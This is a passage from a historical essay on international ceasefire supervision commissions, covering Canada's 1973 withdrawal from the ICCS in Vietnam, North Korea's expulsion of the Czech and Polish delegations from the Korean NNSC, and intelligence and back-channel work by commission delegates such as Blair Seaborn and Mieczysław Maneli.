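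Publicity could embarrass a government, but it could not get a team to the scene of an attack. It also gave the public only one member's version, without the opposing view that had accompanied the 1962 Special Report.

The two sides alleged some 18,000 ceasefire violations, and more than 76,000 people were reported killed, wounded or missing. The alleged violations amounted to nearly 300 for each of the ICCS's sixty-two teams, so the commission could have investigated only a fraction of them even if its members had agreed on everything. The Canadians had little sense of achievement. Valour Canada's *Vietnam Ceasefire Enforcement* quotes an officer who estimated that he spent eight weeks of his six months in traffic and another six weeks trying to complete a single telephone call, and that his actual work would have taken four days at home.

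### Washington tries to keep Canada in

William Porter, an under secretary of state, met Sharp for an hour and a quarter on 8 March in the first American attempt to change Canada's mind. Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that Canadian doubts were "deep and genuine". Sharp thought North Vietnam and the PRG would pursue what they wanted by any means necessary. Even a good commission could not help then, and this one was far from good because Poland and Hungary protected the northern side. He believed that if peace lasted, it would be because of relations between the great powers, American influence in Hanoi and the threat of renewed bombing, and that the commission was an "unessential fifth wheel".

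Porter replied that Canada was the most effective member and that others needed its voice as a basis for action. He repeatedly asked what the United States could do to help, but Sharp made no suggestions. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the Canadians "selfish gripers" on the telephone that same day.

Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, urged Nixon two weeks later to call the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, because Canada had been the "prime mover" in the ICCS. According to handwritten notes, Nixon refused at 1.40 p.m. on 22 March but made the call at 3.48. On 27 March Sharp announced that Canada would stay for another sixty days and then review its position. Senior Canadian officials later told the American embassy that foreign pressure, especially from Washington, had been an important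 factor.

### The helicopters of 7 April

Eleven days after that announcement, North Vietnamese air-defence units fired on two ICCS helicopters carrying inspectors near Route 9 in Quang Tri, South Vietnam's northernmost province. Machine-gun fire hit the first, which landed without casualties. An anti-aircraft missile hit the second and killed everyone on board.

Most accounts put the death toll at nine, though some put it at eleven. The nine were Captain Charles Laviolette of Canada, an Indonesian lieutenant colonel, two Hungarian officers, two PRG liaison officers, two American pilots and a Filipino crew chief. North Vietnamese troops had killed officers from Hungary, a friendly communist state, and from the PRG, the movement they were fighting for, which suggests that they did not know or did not care who was on board.

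The flight had much of what the protocol called for. It carried inspectors from both halves of the commission and liaison officers from the party whose cooperation they needed, and the ICCS had painted its aircraft white. But the operator was Air America, which the CIA secretly owned, so the inspectors were travelling with one belligerent's pilots over territory where the other side's gunners were active. The inspectors' right to move about as "reasonably required" was of little use if the missile crew had not received an order to respect it.

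A second shooting incident involving a helicopter followed within weeks. On 2 May Sharp said the evidence showed that the situation was "worse, not better" than in March. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1083 From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State*, written soon afterwards, reports that Canadian editorials almost unanimously supported withdrawal. Trudeau's minority government depended on the votes of the New Democratic Party, which had opposed even the first extension. The embassy thought that another extension without visible improvement in Vietnam could bring the government down.

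The embassy also considered tying the question to overall relations between the United States and Canada, but saw risks. Canada might refuse, and the United States might then feel obliged to retaliate. Or Canada might agree and expect major concessions in the dispute over the two countries' trade agreement on cars. The embassy advised the State Department to be ready to look for another country.

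### Two explanations for leaving

On 29 May Trudeau told Nixon that Canada would leave the ICCS on 31 July, not 30 June as planned. Kissinger noted in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Trudeau avoided a full explanation. Trudeau called Canada's nineteen years of ceasefire supervision the decisive element in the decision, and said he implied criticism only of the Vietnamese parties' lack of good faith.

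Sharp was blunter with reporters. In Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973), he argues that a commission can help to police an agreement when both parties have entered into it genuinely, but has "no chance of enforcing" one. He then blames the Poles and Hungarians, saying their actions had shown that they supported one side. Trudeau had left them out of his letter, perhaps because it would have been tactless to criticise two other members of the commission to another head of government. But Sharp had made the same complaint to Porter in March.

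Canada also gave about nine weeks' notice of its departure, although the protocol called for three months. In its defence, it could cite the condition on which it had joined.

### The Polish and Hungarian votes

Canadian and American officials accused Poland and Hungary of obstruction. The American embassy in Ottawa said talks with the Polish and Hungarian governments had so far done little to reduce it. These judgements come from governments in the opposing bloc, but they are consistent with Poland's conduct in the old commission, where it had deliberately dragged out the inquiry at Pakha.

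The agreement gave Hungary and Poland some defence for refusing to sign a finding. It made the signatories responsible for carrying out its terms, required the ICCS to respect South Vietnam's sovereignty, and did not oblige any member to join the others' conclusions. Each side had also accepted a commission that included countries friendly to the other. Canada had a backer too, as Porter assured Sharp that the United States was ready to act in support of it. None of this would excuse keeping a team at its base, because the protocol required an investigation whenever a party asked for one.

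Indonesia stayed when Canada left, although it too had lost an officer in April. Sharp did not accuse Indonesia of taking sides. Unlike Canada, it had not spent nineteen years on the old commission, and it had a more direct interest in a war in its own region.

### Iran takes the seat

The four signatories had to agree on a replacement. According to Reuters' *New Iranian Contingent for Ceasefire Commission Allows Prisoner Exchange to Resume* (1973), about ninety Iranian troops arrived in Saigon on 24 October. By then the ICCS had been inactive for three months, and South Vietnam and the PRG had not exchanged prisoners since July.

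A vacant seat was especially damaging in this commission because its rules called for all four members at every level, so Poland, Hungary and Indonesia could not carry on as three. The day before the Iranians landed, the commission drafted a letter telling Saigon that it was ready to start work again and could now resume supervising the exchanges.

Iran's arrival brought the commission back to four members, but its contingent was less than a third of the 290 people each member was required to provide. The unanimity rule stayed in place, and the political balance was unchanged because the shah was an ally of the United States. Canada's press briefings had been its own policy rather than commission procedure, so Iran was not obliged to continue them.

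The fighting continued. The Reuters dispatch gives two figures for Saigon's count of the dead between the ceasefire and October, 48,000 in one place and 40,000 in another. The commission visited Hanoi in January 1974. It still existed when North Vietnam began its final offensive in the spring of 1975, and North Vietnamese troops entered Saigon, where it had its headquarters, on 30 April. Under Article 18, the ICCS was to stop work at the request of a government formed after free elections in the South, but those elections never took place.

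### Cover for a withdrawal

Critics of the agreement have regarded the ICCS as a cosmetic addition to an American exit, and parts of the text support that view. The provisions with firm dates required American troops to leave, their bases to close and prisoners to be returned, all within sixty days. The agreement left the future of the North Vietnamese troops in the South to later talks between two governments that were trying to destroy each other.

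The American withdrawal also needed little help from inspectors. Prisoners had to be returned at least as fast as the troops left, so each side could stop if the other did. The French and Viet Minh armies had separated in much the same way in 1954. When the last American combat troops left at the end of March 1973, the ICCS had been working for two months and many of its teams for about one.

The American government behaved as though it wanted the commission to last. Most of the sixty-two teams had work to do after the withdrawal. Nixon telephoned Trudeau a week before the withdrawal was due to end, and American diplomats were still trying to keep Canada on the commission in May, after the troops had left. Washington may have wanted this even if it did not expect the ceasefire to hold, because a working commission would also have made the settlement look sounder than it was. The Ottawa embassy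 listed "keeping peace machinery intact" among the reasons for Canada to stay, and Nixon's government probably wanted that both to preserve the peace and to keep up appearances.

A simple majority rule would have done little to save the ICCS because Canada and Indonesia would still have needed Poland's or Hungary's vote, the kind of problem Eden raised in 1954. Two smaller changes look more promising. The negotiators could have treated divided findings as official reports, as in 1954, and had the commission publish them itself. Outsiders would then have had a record of the violations from all four members instead of Canada's briefings alone, and that record would have continued after Canada withdrew.

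It would not have stopped the war. All three members of the old commission had condemned the American build-up in 1962, but the build-up continued. Sharp told Porter that the ceasefire depended on what Hanoi and Saigon wanted and on what Hanoi thought the United States would do, which is a more convincing explanation than any based on voting. In August 1973, two weeks after the Canadians left, a congressional ban on American combat operations in Indochina took effect. The threat of bombing, one of the three things Sharp thought might keep the peace, then lost most of its force.

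## North Korea's expulsion of the Czech and Polish delegations, 1993–1995

After the UN Command renounced the arms limits in June 1957, both sides reported only on troops entering and leaving Korea. The NNSC evaluated these reports but had no inspectors to check them. All four countries nevertheless remained members until 1993. In Hays and Polišenská, Stanisław Pawlak, who joined the Polish delegation as a legal adviser in January 1957, recalls that four officers from the delegations analysed the weekly figures and reported to the commission's weekly meeting. This work required few people. The Polish delegation shrank from 301 members on arrival to seven by the end of the 1980s, and the Swiss delegation had nine members in 1959 and six in 1994.

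### Why both Koreas wanted it kept

North Korea had wanted the commission to survive in 1956, when its allies held half the seats. South Korea had wanted it dissolved, mainly because of the Czechoslovak and Polish officers in its ports, but those officers had since left. Margaret Gnoinska, a historian of the Cold War, writes in Hays and Polišenská that neither side wanted the blame for ending the commission, and that doing so would have meant amending the armistice. According to a summary by Zala and colleagues, Swiss officials thought in March 1961 that the commission was perhaps only a house of cards, but they were sure that it would collapse if Switzerland left and that this would discredit the South's policy.

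The NNSC also gave enemies without diplomatic relations a way to communicate. Zhou Enlai called it the "only island of contact in an ocean of non-contact". After North Korean patrol boats seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegation heads used their access to the northern side's senior officer to try to mediate. The Americans got the crew back eleven months later, after signing a letter North Korea had drafted. Zala and colleagues credit the NNSC with helping to prevent further escalation. This may be generous, because in 1969 the head of the Swiss delegation credited the Military Armistice Commission, the only place where Americans and North Koreans met directly.

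*From the Journal of N.M. Shubnikov, 'Information about a Trip to Panmunjom'* (1969) records what the commission's Czechoslovak and Polish generals told a Soviet diplomat at Panmunjom. Their Swedish and Swiss colleagues had told them that the Americans would not start a major attack. If the North invaded, however, the Americans supposedly planned to let its troops advance twenty or thirty kilometres and then destroy them with tactical nuclear missiles. The two generals said they kept the North Koreans informed of possible hostile acts and tried to restrain both sides. Remarks between commission members could therefore reach the North Korean army as both reassurance and warning, whether or not the plan existed.

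The members were careful not to become inspectors again. One Swiss delegation head declined to make an NNSC visit to a tunnel that North Korea had allegedly dug under the Demilitarised Zone, because the Czechoslovaks and Poles rejected such inspections. In the early 1970s, when the two Koreas began to talk about reunification, they used the NNSC's conference building for friendly meetings.

### Two members change sides

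Paragraph 37 of the armistice names the four member states, two nominated by each side, but does not require them to remain friendly to the side that nominated them. Poland and Czechoslovakia kept the North's two seats after communist rule ended in both countries in 1989. Both soon recognised South Korea, which left North Korea without a friendly member on the commission.

Bernard Sandoz led the Swiss delegation from 1990 to 1994, and Zala and colleagues print several of his reports. He believed that North Korea wanted to remove its former allies and was waiting for a pretext. On 25 March 1991 the UN Command appointed a South Korean, Major General Hwang Won-tak, as its senior member on the Military Armistice Commission, a post that only Americans had held. North Korea objected that South Korea had not signed the armistice. Poland replied that each side was free to choose its own senior member,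 which is the better reading of the armistice. But the change mattered to North Korea, which wanted to deal with the United States and now faced a South Korean general.

Two days after the appointment, North Korea began to boycott the Military Armistice Commission. In May it extended the boycott to the NNSC because the NNSC had not protested the appointment, although the armistice gave it no say in the decision. North Korea stopped sending troop reports, refused to accept the other side's, and cut official contact between its armistice officers and the four delegations. The Swiss foreign ministry considered the ban on contact a clear breach of the armistice, but thought the missing reports mattered little in practice because nobody could have checked them.

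On 3 June the North Korean foreign ministry suggested to the Polish and Czechoslovak ambassadors that their delegations make an "honourable" withdrawal. At Panmunjom, North Korean officers restricted the two delegations' travel, visitors (including wives) and daily supply of drinking water.

North Korea also had less use for the commission as an intermediary, just when two of the commission's members ceased to be allies. It joined the United Nations alongside South Korea in September 1991, and according to the four member governments it wanted to replace the armistice with a peace agreement with the United States. Polish diplomats suspected that it now saw the NNSC as an obstacle to direct talks.

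Officials of the four governments met in Bern on 8 August 1991 and agreed on a memorandum. They held that the NNSC was an integral part of the armistice and that one side could not dissolve it alone. Because their governments were not parties to the armistice, they addressed the memorandum to those that were, including North Korea's. The Swedes warned that the commission could hardly survive indefinitely if one side had lost interest in it. North Korea replied that the UN Command had caused the trouble by appointing Hwang.

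### The Czech departure

In September 1992 the four governments met again, in Prague, because Czechoslovakia was about to divide into two states. The Czechoslovak hosts proposed giving the seat to the Czechs or the Slovaks, or having the two hold it jointly or in turn. They opposed leaving it empty because they thought the armistice's principle of parity would then require Sweden or Switzerland to give up a seat too. Naming a different country seemed unrealistic, since China and North Korea would have had to agree on one.

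At the end of December the Czechs and Slovaks decided that the Czech Republic would take over the delegation, and they notified the parties to the armistice. North Korea rejected the decision, arguing that the state named in the armistice no longer existed, and claimed the right to choose a new partner. It also called the notification offensive because nobody had consulted it. Sandoz wrote that some of those involved had expected this reaction and would have preferred to ask Russia and China to intercede first.

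Jaroslav Olsa, later Czech ambassador to South Korea, writes that North Korea told the Czechs in January 1993 to leave their camp as soon as possible (*Images shed light on work of Czechoslovakia*). North Korea barred them from Pyongyang, Seoul and the NNSC's meetings, and denied them medical care. On 5 March the Czech government gave in and decided to bring its officers home. It also expelled thirteen members of the North Korean embassy in Prague, and North Korea withdrew the same number of local staff from the Czech embassy in Pyongyang.

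Olsa dates the departure to 3 April, but Sandoz wrote on 9 April that the officers would leave Korea the next day. Both dates may be right. The Czech embassy in Pyongyang gave a dinner on 6 April, which suggests that the officers had left Panmunjom by then but were still in the country. North Korea let the Polish, Swedish and Swiss generals attend the closing of the camp, and they used the occasion to hold a last full meeting with their Czech colleague.

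Both sides of the Military Armistice Commission agreed that the NNSC could continue with three members. A North Korean general, Li Chan-bok, told Sandoz that his government was looking for a successor it could control. Sandoz thought that North Korea might propose Cuba, Syria, Libya or Iran and then find a reason to expel the Poles. He also thought it might simply expel the Poles and announce that the NNSC no longer existed. The search for a successor does not seem to have been serious. The Czech chargé d'affaires in Pyongyang asked the other diplomats there, and North Korea had not approached any of them.

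### Poland's expired appointment

The Poles stayed in their northern camp for about two more years. They could not go to Seoul, so the Americans bought them what they could not get in the North. In April 1994 North Korea declared that it no longer recognised the NNSC or the Military Armistice Commission. It set up its own military mission at Panmunjom to deal only with the Americans, and Li told Sandoz that the "new house" had no room for neutrals. China disliked the campaign against the delegations but did not oppose it, and that August it decided to withdraw from the Military Armistice Commission.

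The NNSC could still be of some use that summer. In July Sandoz organised a reception for the anniversary of the armistice. He invited the South in the commission's name but did not mention the commission in the North's invitation. The North Koreans came, and their general insulted Hwang in public and refused to drink a toast with him. Two days later, however, the North Koreans proposed a private meeting between the two sides' secretaries.

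In November 1994 the North Korean foreign ministry told Poland that its appointment to the NNSC under paragraph 37 no longer had legal effect. Zala and colleagues date the expulsion of the Polish delegation to 28 February 1995. Pawlak writes that Poland decided in June to withdraw from Panmunjom, after long discussions and under North Korean pressure. By his account, Poland remained a member of the NNSC after leaving the camp. Its delegates have since come to meetings through South Korea.

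### Whether a side could withdraw its nomination

The armistice has no procedure for cancelling a nomination or replacing a member state. It names the four member states and can be amended only by agreement of both sides, so North Korea needed the UN Command's consent if it wanted a different member. In Vietnam, all four signatories of the Paris agreement had to approve Iran before it could take Canada's seat in 1973.

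North Korea's best argument was that the seats existed to give each side inspectors it trusted. Poland no longer served that purpose, and in 1953 the North had not agreed to a commission of four states friendly to South Korea. This is a good reason to negotiate a new membership, but it does not show that Poland had lost its appointment. The armistice's only test of neutrality was that a state's combat forces had not fought in Korea, and a democratic Poland still met it. The North Korean and Chinese commanders had also nominated Poland jointly, though the Chinese had left such decisions to the North Koreans since 1958.

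The Czech case was less clear, because Czechoslovakia had ceased to exist and the armistice did not say who should inherit its seat. The four governments had accepted at Prague that the parties to the armistice would have to endorse whatever the Czechs and Slovaks decided. North Korea was therefore entitled to object to a decision it learned of only afterwards. But it then had some duty to propose another country, and it never filled the seat.

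The UN Command was in a weak position to insist on the armistice terms because it had suspended inspections and renounced the arms limits without the northern side's agreement. Sandoz remarked that the two sides had reversed positions since the 1950s, when the South wanted the neutrals to leave. Neither side's earlier breach made a later one lawful, but both had shown that a party could disable the commission without amending the armistice.

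The legal arguments also made little difference at Panmunjom. The armistice obliged North Korea to provide the delegations with transport and communications, but North Korea controlled the road, the water and the hospital. The UN Command could keep the Swedish and Swiss delegations on its own side of the line, but it could not stop North Korea from expelling the Czechs and Poles.

### What the remaining members do

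The three governments still meet every year. Their officials responsible for Asia hold these consultations in each capital in turn, and the three heads of delegation have taken part since 2012, according to *Newsletter 3 26* (2026) from the Korea-Vereinigung, a Swiss-Korean association. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Capital Level Consultations of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* (2025) reports a meeting in Stockholm in April 2025. A year later the governments met in Warsaw, where they reviewed the commission's "operational tasks" and, in the *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States* (NNSC Member States, 2026), called the armistice the only legally binding instrument for avoiding hostilities in Korea.

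Those tasks now lie almost entirely in the South. The *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures* says the NNSC observes all of the United Nations Command's investigations of alleged armistice violations. Since 2005 the Swedes and Swiss have also monitored the large annual exercises of American and South Korean forces, at the request of the UN Command's then commander, an American general. Sture Theolin, the Swedish delegation head, told Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, that the two delegations checked whether the exercises were defensive and complied with the armistice. He said they would devote most of their resources to verifying the UN Command's compliance.

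Theolin was speaking at the NNSC's 3,000th meeting in January 2007, where officials conceded that their presence was largely symbolic. The Swedish and Swiss generals met every week, and a Polish general joined them a few times a year. Poland's visits have some legal value because the armistice's quorum rule requires a member nominated by the northern side. Zala and colleagues consider that the NNSC lost its quorum with the expulsions. If Poland's appointment never lapsed, however, one Polish and one Swedish member can still form a quorum.

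The usual case for staying is that the commission's presence shows that the armistice is in force and helps deter war. Gnoinska and several Swiss delegation heads have argued this, but the evidence is thin. Large armies and an American guarantee also supported the armistice, and the commission did not prevent the seizure of the *Pueblo* or the killing of two American officers at Panmunjom in 1976. Theolin pointed out that North Korea kept respecting the ceasefire while denying that the armistice's institutions existed. This suggests that the ceasefire does not depend on the commission.

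In 1994 Sandoz opposed further cuts to his delegation because North Korea would take them as agreement that the NNSC was useless. That argument would justify staying forever, whatever the commission did. He also thought the commission might be needed again if every other channel failed, which was reasonable while its members could still talk to both sides, as the reception that July had shown. But he described its survival as almost artificial, and wondered whether it had become "an island of non-contact in the middle of an ocean of contacts".

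Monitoring the exercises is a better reason to stay, because it gives outsiders an independent opinion on manoeuvres that North Korea denounces as preparations for an attack. The work needs only a few officers and the UN Command's consent. But North Korea does not recognise the monitors, all three countries now enter from the South, and none can check anything in the North. They can report on whether the UN Command keeps the armistice, which is half of the job the negotiators gave the NNSC in 1953.

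## What memoirs and archives show about intelligence work by the delegations

Every delegation reported to its own government, as the host governments must have expected. Some delegates also used their access as inspectors to collect intelligence, and others carried messages between enemies who had no embassies in each other's capitals. Critics often called all of this spying. Some of the claims are supported by archived telegrams and minutes, while others depend on a participant's memoir or an accusation.

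### Charges of espionage in South Korea

The claim that Czechoslovak and Polish inspectors spied in South Korea first came from their opponents. American officials suspected the inspectors of spying while the teams were still in the ports. According to Jonsson, these officials also regarded the two countries as obstacles to American military activities because they were Soviet satellites.

The inspectors had plenty of opportunity to spy. Tomek writes in Hays and Polišenská that the Czechoslovaks could talk to American soldiers every day and visit their bases. But the UN Command already reported arriving troops and weapons to the Military Armistice Commission, where North Korean and Chinese officers sat, so an inspector who passed on those figures revealed very little. To learn more, a spy would have had to notice other things, such as the layout of a base or the details of a new weapon.

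In September 1953 an interpreter in the Polish delegation defected. This may help explain why the Chinese were so afraid later that year that the Czechoslovak officer Vajda would talk. Vajda could have revealed how the allies coordinated their work, which is different from spying on the Americans. The defection does not show that the interpreter's colleagues were spying.

The secret minutes that Smetánka found leave little doubt that Chinese officers directed the delegation in its first year, and their instructions covered its social life. In October 1953 General František Bureš, the head of the Czechoslovak delegation, asked how to treat the growing number of invitations his inspectors were receiving in the South. He was told that the Czechoslovaks and Poles must accept or refuse each invitation together. This made it harder for an officer to defect, but also harder for him to cultivate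 an American source alone, so the allies may have cared more about keeping their own secrets than about learning American ones.

Bureš himself shopped heavily at American military stores and let Americans entertain him and take photographs with him. The Czechoslovak Communist Party punished him, and he lost his command.

### What the Czechoslovaks told Prague

The best evidence of an intelligence role comes from the Czechoslovak side, but it dates from long after the port inspections. Tomek describes a directive of 20 June 1974 under which the delegation had an intelligence function besides its original task. By then the delegation had become a substitute for an embassy in South Korea, with which Czechoslovakia had no diplomatic relations. It sent Prague regular reports on the country's foreign policy, armed forces, politics and economy. An ordinary embassy would have reported on the same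 subjects, and the directive cannot show what inspectors did in the ports eighteen years earlier.

The delegation was also useful for watching North Korea. After China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s, the delegation's head kept in close touch with the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang, and Moscow came to value the Czechoslovaks and Poles as sources of information in a closed country. The North Koreans gave even these allies little help. In the autumn of 1958 they concealed an epidemic of plague. Czechoslovak diplomats discovered it by chance and then ordered vaccine from Prague. The North Koreans also hid illegal minefields in the Demilitarised Zone, and a mine seriously wounded a member of the Polish delegation.

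Reports home can be poor evidence of what a delegate did. Milada Polišenská, a Czech historian, studied those of Ladislav Šimovič, who led the Czechoslovaks on the prisoner commission. Šimovič told Prague that he had accused Thimayya, the Indian chairman, of yielding to terrorism. Polišenská cannot tell whether he said this to Thimayya or only wrote it to look firm. After 27 rounds of voting on the rules for explanations, Šimovič also claimed that Czechoslovak and Polish cooperation had brought the commission under control. The commission's later refusal to use force against the prisoners makes that claim look like boasting.

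The Czechoslovaks also commented on talks that they had not attended, using minutes from the Northern side. They criticised the commander of the Indian guards for reacting irritably, though Polišenská found no such reaction in the minutes. One of Šimovič's staff, Ladislav Bittman, later became a spy and defected to the West in 1968, but this does not show that he was spying in Korea.

### Canadian intelligence from Vietnam

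In May 1967 Gerald Clark, an associate editor of the *Montreal Star* who had just returned from Vietnam, accused Canadian officers on the commission of "betraying their trust" by informing for American intelligence agencies. NZPA-Reuter's *I.C.C. Canadians Allegedly Spied* reported the charge abroad. The accusation was a journalist's, but it came from Canada, which had no obvious interest in embarrassing its own officers.

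Canadian archives have since borne out at least the general claim. According to the abstract reproduced in Canada Declassified's *Canadian Intelligence Activities in Vietnam*, the historian Timothy Andrews Sayle found that newly released records "confirm old assumptions" about such work in the 1950s and 1960s. Canada's foreign ministry kept a file titled *Intelligence Gathering Activities of the Canadian Delegation to the International Commission*, and its defence ministry kept one titled *Canadian Intelligence Collection in Vietnam*. The titles show that officials regarded some of the delegation's work as intelligence, but they don't show how much the officers collected or how.

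Canada had no foreign espionage agency, so its diplomats collected much of its foreign intelligence, mostly openly. From the mid-1950s, Canada, Britain and the United States shared what they learned about North Vietnam. Reporting to Ottawa on conditions in Hanoi was ordinary diplomatic work, but when Canada passed those reports to the United States, an enemy of North Vietnam benefited from access that the North had granted for supervising a ceasefire.

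Historians have largely rejected the view that Canada's conduct on the commission made it complicit in the American war, according to *Six Months in Hanoi*, a study of the Canadian diplomat Marcel Cadieux. That judgement concerns Canadian policy as a whole and does not rule out that Canada shared intelligence. Mieczysław Maneli, who led the Polish delegation in 1963, similarly remembered the Canadians in his memoir, *War of the Vanquished* (1971), as very pro-American but thought they cooperated loyally in trying to make the commission work.

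### Seaborn's messages to Hanoi

The Canadian delegation also gave Washington a way to talk to Hanoi. The main account is the internal study by William Delworth, who visited Hanoi regularly in those years. It draws on Canadian telegrams and occasionally on his own memory.

In Canada Declassified's *Seaborn First Mission*, Delworth traces the idea to a visit by Gordon Cox, the head of the delegation, in November 1962. Pham Van Dong, the North Vietnamese prime minister, told Cox that he wanted some contact with the Saigon government, "however minor", and took him for a walk in the garden without interpreters. Ottawa took almost four months to respond, and did so only after Cox prodded it. It suspected that Hanoi wanted to weaken resistance in the South. It allowed Cox to pass on what he heard, but not to negotiate about matters outside the commission's mandate.

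Rusk, the US secretary of state, flew to Ottawa in the spring of 1964 to ask Canada to do more. The U.S. Department of State's *134. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam* gives his account. Canada would send a new commissioner, Blair Seaborn, an expert on communist affairs who had served in Moscow and would spend much more time in Hanoi than his predecessors. Rusk wanted Seaborn to find out whether Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, felt over-extended or trusted China to back him fully. Seaborn was also to convey American determination and suggest that the North could have trade and food if it left its neighbours alone. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, wanted a blunter warning that the United States would enlarge the war rather than withdraw.

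Seaborn's assignment, codenamed "Bacon", was to carry messages and collect intelligence. He had to transmit messages faithfully in both directions, but Canada did not have to agree with what the Americans said. The Canadian government insisted on issuing his instructions, reviewing the substance of the messages and receiving his reports. By July it felt that the Americans might overlook these conditions, so it set them out in writing.

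Canadian officials knew that critics might accuse Seaborn of "running errands for the Americans". They also feared for his safety in Saigon, where some generals might have been hostile to any contact with the North. Prime Minister Lester Pearson therefore gave him two letters. One authorised him to carry American messages to the North Vietnamese and report their comments. The other was a sympathetic introduction to General Khanh, South Vietnam's prime minister, in case his frequent trips to Hanoi raised questions.

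Pham Van Dong received Seaborn for an hour and a half on 18 June 1964. He commented on the American message but had no specific reply. Seaborn's own observations were probably more valuable to Washington. He saw no evidence for the claims of some American columnists that hunger, war-weariness or discontent was bringing the North Vietnamese government close to collapse. He thought its leaders were convinced that no American military action would succeed. Ottawa shared his reports with Washington and the American embassy in Saigon. Sullivan, the State Department official who had briefed the Canadians, called the reports "a sobering picture".

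Washington sent a harsher message in August, after American and North Vietnamese vessels clashed in the Gulf of Tonkin. Delworth writes in Canada Declassified's *Seaborn Second Mission* that it offered Hanoi few if any openings. A senior American contact nevertheless called the mission "our only channel". The Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the war that newspapers began publishing in 1971, also cover these visits. In *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1*, an entry from that August mentions bunkers and reported preparations to evacuate women and children. If this came from Seaborn, as seems likely, he was observing civil defence in a country that the United States might bomb.

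Hanoi's interest then faded. In December the Americans asked Seaborn to wait for North Vietnam's leaders to approach him, but they did not. In March 1965, after the bombing had begun, Pham Van Dong was "too busy" to see him, so Seaborn had to give his message to Colonel Ha Van Lau, the army's liaison officer with the commission.

Ottawa's control was also weaker than its conditions implied. In May 1965 it told Seaborn to raise Pham Van Dong's Four Points, the North's terms for a settlement, as a basis for negotiation. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Department of State's *317. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam*, the American embassy in Saigon thought this contradicted the agreed message and asked him to wait. Ottawa then sent new instructions that matched the agreed message. Canada had promised only to deliver American messages faithfully, but here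 it also gave up its own attempt to start talks.

In July 1973 the *Globe and Mail* made a more serious charge against Canada, which is harder to prove. Citing the Pentagon Papers, it reported that Pearson had gone along with American plans to bomb the North when he met President Johnson in May 1964. Delworth doubted that Johnson would have announced a decision he did not make until the following February. But he could not refute the charge, because Canadian records contained almost nothing about the conversation.

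Hanoi knew whom Seaborn was speaking for, so carrying the messages was not espionage. His reports on morale were closer to espionage, because the North Vietnamese had admitted him as a commissioner, though they could guess that he would describe what he saw. Delworth notes in Canada Declassified's *Seaborn Third Mission* that Seaborn had legitimate commission business in Hanoi apart from Bacon. That made the commission useful cover for his work for the Americans.

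### Maneli, Lewandowski and the Polish channel

The Polish delegates had close relations with Hanoi and could also meet the government in Saigon. The historian Margaret Gnoinska obtained and translated the telegrams of one of the delegates, Maneli, for *Poland and Vietnam, 1963*. They are better evidence of his contacts than the memoir he published after defecting to the United States in 1968, because he wrote them at the time, although he may have wanted to impress his superiors.

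*Secret Telegram from Maneli (Saigon) to Spasowski (Warsaw)*, dated 29 May 1963, summarises Maneli's talks with Pham Van Dong, the current and previous North Vietnamese foreign ministers, and the Soviet ambassador, Suren Tovmassian. Maneli's first point was the need to keep to a policy of "not activating" work, apparently the commission's. If so, a commissioner was discussing with one of the parties how to keep the inspectors idle, much as the Czechoslovaks and Poles had done in Korea. Two days later Maneli added that his talk with Pham Van Dong had lasted two hours instead of the planned one and had covered President Diem's quarrel with the Americans in detail.

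Diem's brother and adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, soon showed interest in the Poles as well. In a telegram on 30 August, Maneli reported that the Italian and French ambassadors had arranged for him to meet Nhu at a reception. Nhu welcomed him with "ostentatious kindness" and invited him for a talk, and Tovmassian advised him to go. The telegram shows that influential people wanted the two men to meet, but it does not mention any message from Hanoi or show that North and South were negotiating.

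Hanoi's motives were partly tactical. In a telegram of 3 October, Maneli reported that the North Vietnamese hoped to exploit the tension between Diem and the United States and were not ready to stop fighting. Ottawa had suspected much the same when it warned Cox in March. South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed Diem and Nhu a month after Maneli's telegram, so nobody can know whether the contact would have led to talks.

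In 1966 Janusz Lewandowski, by then the head of the Polish delegation, became a go-between for the United States and North Vietnam in contacts that the Americans codenamed Marigold. He met Lodge in Saigon through the Italian ambassador, Giovanni D'Orlandi, and travelled to Hanoi. The two sides were to meet in Warsaw that December but did not, and Poland blamed American air raids near Hanoi.

Pasztor writes in *Unsuccessful attempt at starting Polish-Italian mediation in the Vietnam conflict* that Moscow had to approve and coordinate Polish diplomats' peace initiatives. Słowiak found no such control over the delegation's daily work in the 1950s. Both may be right, because Moscow had much more reason to supervise talks with Washington than an inquiry into travel permits.

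### The commission of 1973

There is less evidence about intelligence work on the ICCS. Its inspectors flew with Air America, which gave the CIA a chance to learn where the teams were going, but this does not show that any delegation worked for the agency. Lansdowne and colleagues include recollections of the ICCS by two Canadians, Geoff Charlebois and Gabriel Lessard, written about fifty years later. Canada's press briefings had less to do with espionage than the confidential reports from the earlier commission did, because anyone could read the resulting news stories, including the governments the Canadians were criticising.

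### Fear of spying and limits on inspection

Spying by inspectors gave hosts a plausible reason to restrict them, but it probably explains only a small part of the restrictions. North Korea may have feared that the Swedes and Swiss would pass information to the Americans. But it also hid an epidemic and minefields from its allies, the Czechoslovaks and Poles, so it would probably have limited inspection even by people it trusted.

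The argument is slightly stronger for the South, where the Americans did suspect the Czechoslovaks and Poles. But the restrictions of April 1954 also applied to the Swedes and Swiss.

North Vietnam's conduct in 1965 is the strongest evidence against espionage as its main reason for removing the fixed teams from the ports and border crossings. Seaborn, Canada's best-placed observer, was reporting to Ottawa for Washington's benefit and had told the North Vietnamese that he represented American views. Yet Hanoi let him return after it had removed the teams. His last visit, during a commission meeting, lasted from 30 September to 5 October, according to University of Toronto Libraries. The teams, which included Poles and Indians, could have seen weapons and soldiers moving south, which Seaborn was much less likely to see from the capital.

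### Channels without inspectors

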